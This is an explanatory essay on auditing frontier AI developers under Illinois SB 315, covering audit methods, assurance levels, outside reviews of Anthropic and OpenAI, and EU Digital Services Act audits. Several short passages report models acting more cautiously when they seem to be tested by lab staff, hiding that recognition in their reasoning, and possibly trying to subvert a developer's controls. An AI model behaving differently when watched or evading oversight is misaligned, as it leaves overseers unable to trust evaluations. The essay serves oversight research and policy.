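The Act does not define "substantially complied". Lawyers generally use the phrase to mean that someone met the essential requirements despite minor lapses. In the example, the safety staff tested one of the eleven models late and another not at all. Whether this is substantial compliance must depend partly on which model went untested. An auditor might excuse the lapse if that model was a small variant of one that had already passed, but ten successful tests of weaker models would do little to excuse skipping the most capable model the company had ever built.

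The auditor must make a similar judgment about which deviations are "material". The missing test would probably be material. The late test might not be, particularly if the results were reassuring, and then the auditor could leave it out. An earlier version of the bill would have required the report to include "any identified instances of noncompliance", which would have covered both lapses. Under the final wording, a report with no deviations could mean that the auditor found nothing wrong or that the auditor found ten lapses and considered them all minor. The change spares developers a public list of trivial errors, but it can also hide a series of small delays that may show a control is starting to fail.

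The clause also does not specify how sure the auditor must be. It mentions neither reasonable nor limited assurance, so two auditors could both report substantial compliance after very different amounts of testing. The sixth item helps somewhat, because it lets readers see what the auditor did and discount the conclusion if the auditor did little.

The assessment of internal controls could be the most informative part of the audit, although it is poorly worded. The Act does not define internal controls, and it refers to senior staff responsible for "such implementation" without saying what they are to implement. DLA Piper takes it to mean implementing the framework. The earlier version of the bill was clearer, as it referred to staff responsible for "ensuring compliance". Latham & Watkins give examples of what an auditor might look for: a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic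 risk, written procedures for escalating incidents, periodic internal reviews, and a process for controlling changes to the framework.

Unlike the list of deviations, this assessment does not depend on finding a breach. On a broad reading of the requirement, an auditor could report that the testing rule was badly designed because nobody had the authority to hold back a model after a bad result, even if the developer had followed the rule perfectly. Levi and colleagues read the requirement more narrowly, as covering controls for compliance. An auditor who took that view might check only whether someone made sure the tests happened.

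### What the public and the state receive

The report goes to the developer first. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

The developer makes the redactions, on the same grounds as under SB 53. It must again describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those grounds allow. The developer also publishes the summary, which most people will read instead of the report. A summary that misrepresented the findings about the framework could violate the ban on false statements, though a flattering one probably would not.

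The state has no clear right to see more of the report than the public does. Officials may ask for access, but the developer may make the same redactions in their version, so they gain almost nothing beyond the copy they already have. DLA Piper notes that no provision explicitly entitles any state body to an unredacted report. The first version of the clause would have allowed redactions in the state's version only where federal law required them, so officials could have read the trade secrets.

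The amendment that removed this access also exempted unredacted audit reports from public-records requests if the state obtains them. Legislators therefore seem to have expected that officials would sometimes obtain one, perhaps through an investigation or from a developer who volunteers it. In an ordinary year, though, the auditor hired by the developer will be the only outsider who sees everything.

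That auditor can at least check the redactions. They fall under section 10, and the auditor must receive unredacted versions of whatever the developer published, including earlier audit reports. The auditor for 2029 can therefore compare the full 2028 report with the public copy and say whether the developer removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. The developer could then redact that finding too, but it would have to justify doing so, and the next auditor could review the justification.

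The developer must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". DLA Piper takes "a frontier model" to mean any frontier model, which could mean decades for a company that stays in business. Wilson Sonsini takes it to mean the relevant model, which could mean seven or eight years for a model withdrawn after two or three. The longer period would be more useful to an investigator trying to establish when a company first learned of a weakness, and storing a document costs a company almost nothing.

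### How the clause came about

Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, had already proposed an audit in February 2025, in HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). His second attempt, HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined rules for frontier developers with rules for chatbots that children use.

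The version that passed began in the Senate. On May 11, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, proposed replacing the whole text of SB 315, a dormant bill from January 2025. Her first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), had a short audit clause that would have applied from January 2027. It required the auditor to follow "best practices" and set no conditions on competence or financial ties.

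John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, told a committee that nothing in the bill would "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). He was right about that draft. On May 19, eight days after filing it, Edly-Allen filed a rewrite, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which contains the final audit clause. According to Schweikert, the changes drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

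| | HB 3506 | HB 4705 | SB 315, May 11 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the auditor | "Reputable" | "Reputable", with compliance and technical experts | Follows "best practices" | Competence, no financial interest, no pay that depends on results |
| Lapses the report must include | All, and cases of ambiguous compliance | All | All that the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
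| Must the auditor flag unclear promises? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| State access on request | Unredacted | Unredacted | Redactions only where federal law requires | Redacted |
| Publication of the report | Within 90 days | Not required | Required, no deadline | Within 30 days, with a summary |

The rewrite addressed Curran's objection and gave the public a firm publication date and an account of the auditor's methods. It also reduced what the auditor must report and what the state may see. Schweikert does not say who asked for which changes, so the record does not show who wanted the state to have less access.

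Two further amendments did not change the audit requirement. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on May 21 and the House by 110 to 0 on May 27. The five senators who voted against it were all Republicans, but Curran voted for it and later became a co-sponsor. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that the Act will regulate, testified in favour of it. OpenAI wanted the large states to converge on one approach in the absence of a federal law, and called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to Crowell & Moring. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to fit the laws of all three states. If that framework is still in use in 2028, an auditor will check whether OpenAI follows it.

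Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, thought the audit undermined this convergence, because the three states were supposed to begin with the same rules. Only Illinois requires the audit, but it does not conflict with the other states' rules, and a developer can publish one framework for all three and have it audited once. Kudon also called audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. Startups are exempt unless their revenue passes $500 million, which he argued will not be much money as the industry grows.

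The more serious objection was that there might be no one able to carry out the audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told senators that the bill would have private firms make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The trade association NetChoice argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) to the House that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier safety, so developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties. It asked the House to remove the audit requirement, or to commission a study first and require audits only once the foundations for them were in place.

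NetChoice complained that auditors could not assess an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" or a child's "severe emotional distress", but those phrases come from HB 4705 and do not appear in SB 315. Under SB 315, auditors check whether a company ran the tests it promised, which is similar to what auditors in other fields do every day. They do not have to decide how much risk is reasonable, but they would still have to judge which deviations are material and whether the company substantially complied. NetChoice was right that there is no standard for making these judgments about a frontier developer.

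Didech thought there were enough potential auditors. He told Capitol News Illinois that a "robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms was already developing and that large international accounting firms could perform the audits. Latham & Watkins, however, expects the pool to be small at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. The House did not take up NetChoice's proposal for a study and kept the 2028 start date, which gave auditors and developers about nineteen months from the vote to prepare.

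## How auditors test whether a safety process operates

The Illinois Act prescribes what an audit report must contain but leaves the methods to the auditor. Financial and data security auditors already have several techniques for checking whether people follow a procedure, and most would work at an AI developer. Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework that a safety committee will review every new model before release, but it skipped the review in two of last year's twelve release decisions. When the audit begins, the auditor knows about the promise but not about the skipped reviews.

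### From asking to testing

Interviews take little effort but give the weakest evidence. The head of safety may say in good faith that the committee reviews every release, because nobody told her about the two that went out without review. Her answer mainly shows how she understands the rule. But an engineer might mention that his team calls small updates "refreshes" and never sends them to the committee, and then the auditor knows where to look. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Talking to people does help an auditor learn how a company works, but the auditor still has to check what they say against other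 evidence.

Written records are an obvious source of evidence. Suppose an auditor asks for the minutes of the committee that reviews releases and finds ten sets, each dated before a release. The minutes are decent evidence that ten reviews took place, but poor evidence that the committee read the test results with any care. They also don't show that two reviews are missing.

Inspecting documents also lets an outsider compare a company's summary with the data behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this with a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative in its summary. METR also criticized the survey's small sample, in which a single answer mattered more than it would in a larger one.

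An auditor who sits in on a committee meeting can observe what minutes tend to leave out, such as whether anyone in the room could stop a launch. This is better evidence than a document for that meeting, but it covers no others, and people behave well when an auditor is watching. Accountants often rank observation below documents because a file can cover the whole year. Evaluators who work inside a company for months can watch many ordinary meetings, but they may come to like their hosts. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such an arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

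To trace a decision, the auditor picks one release and follows it through every record it should have left: the launch request, the test results, the committee's minutes, the sign-off, and the record of when customers got access. Different people and systems produce these records, so they are hard to fake. The auditor should pick from a list of launches rather than from the minutes, because the two releases that the committee never reviewed won't appear in its minutes. Tracing can also expose a review that made no difference, for example if the committee asked for another test on Tuesday, the company launched on Wednesday, and the results came in a week later. However, tracing one release shows only whether the process worked for that release.

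The auditor can repeat some of the company's tests on the same version of the model and compare the scores, rather than rely on the company's account. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors with this kind of access to catch companies that report only their favourable results. The auditor can repeat a test only if the developer has kept that version of the model, the prompts and the scoring rules. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a small difference in scores is not evidence of a problem. Repeating a test exactly also repeats its flaws. If the company's testers underrated the model's hacking skills because they gave it poor tools, an auditor who uses the same tools will underrate them too.

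Auditors can avoid inheriting those flaws by designing their own tests. This is the only technique that can show a model is dangerous when all the documentation suggests it is safe. If testers get the model to produce a working cyberattack, they have proved that it can, but three weeks of failed attempts show only that those testers did not get one with the access they had. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

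Models may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. In August 2026, according to Krywko, the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models answered supposed employees of AI labs more cautiously. An auditor whom the model takes for a lab employee could therefore see better behaviour than customers do. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary use does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, which is a reason to combine such sampling with deliberate tests.

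Even a perfect test of one model can lead auditors to wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several examples. The auditor may test the flagship product but not a riskier internal version. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still comply with them when it runs inside software that chains many steps together. The public interface may be secure while the servers that store the model's weights are not.

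Tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version before release could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it now has an agreement to work inside OpenAI, so it has an interest in this argument, but the order of events supports it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitoring covers every deployment. Testing the model itself would not reveal gaps in that coverage, so an auditor of a framework needs the weaker techniques as well as the strong ones.

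### How many decisions to check

Auditors can seldom apply these techniques to every case, so they take samples. The earlier calculation used a known failure rate to find how often a sample would contain no failures. In practice, the auditor has a sample with no failures and must infer what the failure rate could be.

If a share p of all cases are failures, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

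(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure rate were any higher, a sample of that size would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the result is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean cases in the sample | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answers for all but the smallest samples. Finding no failures in 59 cases supports the claim that the failure rate is under about 5%, while finding none in 20 supports only a claim that it is under about 14%.

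Samples of this size suit controls that operate thousands of times a year, such as reviewing alerts from a system that monitors how people use a model. Even for these controls, it helps to convert the failure rate into a number of cases. If the company had 10,000 alerts, a rate just under 5% would mean that staff ignored almost 500 of them.

Release decisions are much rarer. Suppose two of the twelve skipped review, and the auditor checks six of the twelve at random. The chance that the first skipped review is among the six unchecked decisions is 6/12. If it is, the chance that the second is also among them is 5/11. The chance of both is therefore about 0.23, so in almost one audit out of four the auditor would find six perfect reviews and miss both failures.

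Checking nine of the twelve decisions cuts the chance of missing both skipped reviews to about 5%. But if the company skipped only one review, nine checks would miss it a quarter of the time, and eleven would miss it one time in twelve. Six clean checks are also weak evidence about the other decisions. At the usual 95% standard, they rule out four or more skipped reviews among the twelve, but not three, so a company that skipped the review for a quarter of its releases could still pass the audit.

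The auditor should therefore check all twelve decisions, which is few enough to be manageable. Checking them all also avoids relying on the sampling formulas, which assume that every decision is equally likely to be a failure, or at least equally likely to be picked. That assumption rarely holds here, because a company is most tempted to skip a review when a rival has just launched something and the deadline is tight. An auditor who deliberately picks the riskiest launches will probably find more failures, but can no longer use the formulas to draw conclusions about the other launches.

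An auditor who checks that all twelve reviews happened can still sample the evidence behind each decision. One evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts of a model at work, and the auditor can read a random selection of them.

### Four levels of assurance

The techniques an auditor can use depend on what the company lets the auditor see. Brundage and colleagues built their scale of AI Assurance Levels around this access. For each level, they set out the auditor's access, what the auditor can detect and, most usefully, what the auditor still has to take on trust.

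| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can detect | Time and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, used from outside, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents and key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
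| 2, moderate | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Months; $1 million or more |
| 3, high | All models, and any system, process, decision or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several years; several million dollars a year |
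| 4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little, beyond the absence of wholly new evasion methods | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

The authors report "very high uncertainty" about the costs. Several work at organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have direct experience of the field and would also benefit from its growth.

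An auditor at level 1 would probably miss the two skipped reviews. Brundage and colleagues say such an audit cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice, and they acknowledge that some other fields would not call it an audit. At level 2 the auditor reads release checklists and escalation logs, and could conclude, in one of the paper's examples, that a company followed its "release gate" for a particular deployment. Illinois requires a conclusion about whether a developer complied with its framework, which is hard to support with less than level 2 access to the organisation's records. The Act does not mention levels, and a developer could argue that only lesser access was "reasonably necessary".

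Brundage and colleagues recommend at least level 1 for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. In January 2026, they considered level 1 already achievable. They expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods.

The upper levels need technology that does not yet exist in a usable form. To rule out a secret training run, a level 3 auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power, which is technically hard to do reliably. The auditor also needs automated monitoring to detect when a model's behaviour drifts or a deployment changes. Level 4 adds hardware that can prove what it has been running, and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. The paper offered a guess that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year,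 but only if large investments began soon. Level 4 is meant for unusual uses, such as verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat. A state does not need that much assurance to check whether a company held its committee meetings.

### What outside reviewers have found

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Assessments were done once, focused on models, and rarely looked at how companies were run. As exceptions that year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems, and outsiders reviewed the safety work behind gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

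The closest thing to an audit was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing significantly to a catastrophe through autonomous actions was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR agreed with the assessment. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first level 1 audits.

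METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's arguments in the first half of 2026 and was more critical. In March, METR (2026) considered the same kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

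In May, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. This was the report with the miscounted survey answer. METR accepted the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

In both cases, METR drew confidence from what had happened since the release. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and nobody had publicly reported that it could automate a key field of research. This is sensible evidence about how risky the model turned out to be, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. An auditor testing whether a release process works has to set such evidence aside and ask whether the company had good enough reasons at the time. The reviews did have some effect on the documents, since Anthropic prepared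 revised versions of both reports and METR reviewed the changes.

METR had much deeper access when it studied Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team examined internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, although other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

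The public can check little of this. Anthropic allowed METR to state its main conclusions about risk freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers now have to trust METR's judgment, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

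Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. No outsider could have raised that doubt with the same authority from the public report alone.

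Since then, developers have begun to let evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". The team has six researchers with company laptops and office space, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Chiodo had objected to an earlier outline of the plan, arguing that any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, because some of these details would help competitors or attackers, and a reviewer's freedom to object publicly discourages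 abuse.

OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, during training and internal use as well as in tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

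The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support this. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests and some of OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about internal-only models, although the full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The restriction is awkward because internal use is one of the dangers that the state laws require frameworks to address, and the one outsiders can see least.

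*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Outside reviews so far have mostly tested a company's argument about risk, or its models. None of METR's published reviews traced every release decision over a year to check whether staff had followed the framework. Tracing decisions this way would be closer to what Illinois will require. The existing reviews are therefore weak evidence about how well a compliance audit would work, although they are good evidence that a developer can open its files to outsiders without disaster.

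### Following a bad framework perfectly

Scott Wisor worries that a company could keep every promise under the Illinois Act and still release something risky. The same worry applies to any audit of this kind. Suppose the committee must demand extra safeguards only if a model can carry out an entire cyberattack without human help. It meets before all twelve releases, notes each time that the model fell slightly short of that threshold, and approves the launch. The auditor traces all twelve decisions and finds nothing wrong, even though the company has released a model that does nine-tenths of the work of an attack for a novice.

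One reply is that auditors can judge the framework too. Brundage and colleagues want them to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, as well as with its own policies. METR's reviews come close to this, since METR asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, not only whether Anthropic had produced the report it promised. But Brundage and colleagues concede that no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is universally accepted or detailed enough. Until one is, two competent auditors could disagree about the same threshold, and a developer could fairly complain that its grade depended on which auditor it hired.

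Anyone can criticise a published framework, as academics already do, but only someone with access to the company can find out whether it follows the framework. A compliance audit gives critics this information, so they can concentrate on whether a committee's threshold makes sense instead of arguing about whether the committee met. This works only if the framework is precise enough to criticise and the auditor makes clear that finding that a company followed its rule does not mean the rule is good enough.

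### How long a finding lasts

In early November, METR published its view of the models that Anthropic had just over sixteen weeks earlier, on July 15. A yearly audit will be slower. An Illinois auditor who covers all of 2028 may report in 2029 on a model that the company released in January 2028 and has since replaced. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing filters, tools and instructions even when the underlying model stays the same.

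The objection that audit findings go out of date applies more to tests of models than to checks of procedures. A finding that a model can't help with a cyberattack may stop being true as soon as the company gives the model a new tool. A finding that the committee reviewed all twelve releases remains true, and it is useful evidence about the thirteenth as long as the same committee works under the same rules.

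Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as the behaviour of the public interface, and alert auditors when a system differed from the version they had examined. Auditors would state the conditions on which each conclusion rests, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer held. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must seek an amendment to its approval.

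Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. Auditors could not keep up if every filter adjustment triggered one, but reviewing only new flagship models would miss cases where a new tool makes an older model dangerous.

Illinois requires only a yearly audit, but its wording allows more frequent checks. A developer could retain its auditor in January and have each release checked within days, while the records are complete and people still remember what they decided. The yearly report would then combine the twelve release checks with one review of governance. The auditor should check each release after launch, because an auditor whose approval the company needs beforehand becomes part of the release process and would end the year auditing its own work.

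## Independent audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Legally required audits in the EU have covered a full year of compliance by social networks, marketplaces and search engines, but no frontier AI developer has yet had such an audit. In late 2024, the companies began publishing the audit reports that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. The comparison is useful because the DSA, like the American AI laws, combines simple duties with a much vaguer duty to assess and reduce serious risks.

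### Which services, which duties, which auditors

The audit rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations in the EU's General Court and lost, and both have appealed, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

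Articles 34 and 35 are the parts of the DSA most similar to a frontier AI framework. In the text issued by the Council of the European Union, Article 34 requires each company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks its service creates. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and users' well-being. The company must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks.

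The audit covers more than these two articles. Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor checks every due diligence duty in the DSA's third chapter and any commitments the company has made under the EU's codes of conduct. Some duties are trivial, such as naming a contact point for authorities, while others concern how a platform handles reports of illegal content, labels advertisements or explains its recommendation algorithms.

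The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the DSA limits its choice more tightly than Illinois does. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. No firm may audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, and the fee may not depend on the result. The European Commission's regulation on DSA audits counts advice on internal controls, and even one-off tests of a content moderation system, as related services, but it lets the firm that audits the company's accounts audit its DSA compliance too.

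DSA auditors also have broader access. They can ask to see data, visit premises, use test environments and interview staff, and the company must help them get information from contractors. The audit report must include the agreement between the auditor and the company as an annex, so readers can see what the auditor agreed and declined to do.

### How an auditor reaches a conclusion

Article 16(5) is a simple example of the process. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must tell that person "without undue delay" what it decided and how to contest the decision. The DSA does not define undue delay in hours. A video platform might set a benchmark of 72 hours and build a system that alerts staff when a reply is nearly late. Before the audit begins, the platform must give the auditor this benchmark, a description of the controls and its past measurements.

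The auditor first estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, which the Commission's regulation divides into three parts. Inherent risk is the chance of a failure given the nature of the service and the duty. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The regulation gives no formula, but accountants often multiply the three:

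audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If the inherent risk is 80% and the company's checks would miss half of all failures, an auditor who wants an overall risk of 5% can accept a detection risk of 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the checks would miss only a tenth of failures, the auditor could accept a detection risk of more than 60% and do much less testing. Weak controls therefore make an audit more expensive. The inputs are judgments, however, so the results are less precise than they look.

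The auditor must also set a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would change the conclusion, and state it in the report. For late replies, the threshold might be 5% of cases. Illinois tells auditors to report "material deviations" but doesn't make them state their threshold.

For every duty, the auditor then has to test the company's controls and analyse the evidence of compliance directly. On the video platform, that could mean checking that the alert system works and comparing a year's reports with the replies. The regulation requires further tests, such as filing dummy reports and timing the answers, only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. The same condition applies to tests of algorithms, which can include simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. The auditor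 must justify the size of any sample.

For Articles 34 and 35, the regulation also requires the auditor to analyse whether the company identified its risks "appropriately" and whether its measures work, partly by comparing the situation before and after the company introduced them. On paper, a DSA audit therefore covers both design adequacy and operating effectiveness.

### From conclusion to publication

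For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance. For example, if the platform answered 99% of reports within 72 hours and the auditor accepts that limit, the conclusion is "positive". If the auditor thinks the platform complied but should tighten its benchmark or keep better records, the conclusion is "positive with comments". If a fifth of the replies came late, it is "negative". An auditor who can't reach any of these conclusions must explain why.

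The auditor combines the conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. This is a severe rule for a law with dozens of auditable duties. A company with an independent 6% chance of failing each of 70 duties would have only about a 1% chance of passing them all.

An auditor who gives anything other than a clean opinion must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company must respond within a month in an audit implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but must give reasons and describe any alternative steps it has taken. The following year's auditor checks how the company handled the previous audit.

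The full reports go to the Commission and the national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. According to EUR-Lex, the public version comes out three months after the audit is complete, and the company may remove confidential information from it. The first audit may take a year from the start of the period it covers, so the public could wait about fifteen months to learn of a failure in the first week.

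### What the auditors found

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in late 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, audited X. All the first reports except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

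KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the most complete count of the second round of audits, in late 2025. It covers 23 services. Two others, Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published audit reports by December 2025. KPMG conducts some of these audits itself, so it is partly assessing its own profession's work.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
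|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement. It may be, but the figures for individual duties exclude those on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and the second round included four services that had not been audited before. One of them, the pornography site Stripchat, which the Commission has since removed from its list of very large platforms, received the only fully positive opinion. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round but the largest share of them of any service in the second, although it had the same auditor.

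The duties that services failed most often were concrete. Article 16(5), the duty to reply to people who report illegal content, had the highest share of negative conclusions, up from 15% to 43%. About a quarter of the conclusions were negative on the duties to suspend people who keep filing unfounded reports, to notify users of the outcome of their complaints, and to publish certain statistics.

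| Duty, second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a contact point for authorities, Art. 11(1) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply to people who report illegal content, Art. 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors, Art. 28(1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks, Art. 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the documents behind the assessment, Art. 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
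| Reduce systemic risks, Art. 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were willing to fail a company when its logs showed late replies, but on the broad duties about systemic risk they mostly passed the company and added comments. This is probably because a late email is easier to prove than a failure to protect elections or public health, not because platforms comply better with the broad duties.

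Companies were still publishing the third round at the start of December 2026, so there is no full count yet. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that child safety and generative AI dominate the new reports. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

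### Who decides what the law means

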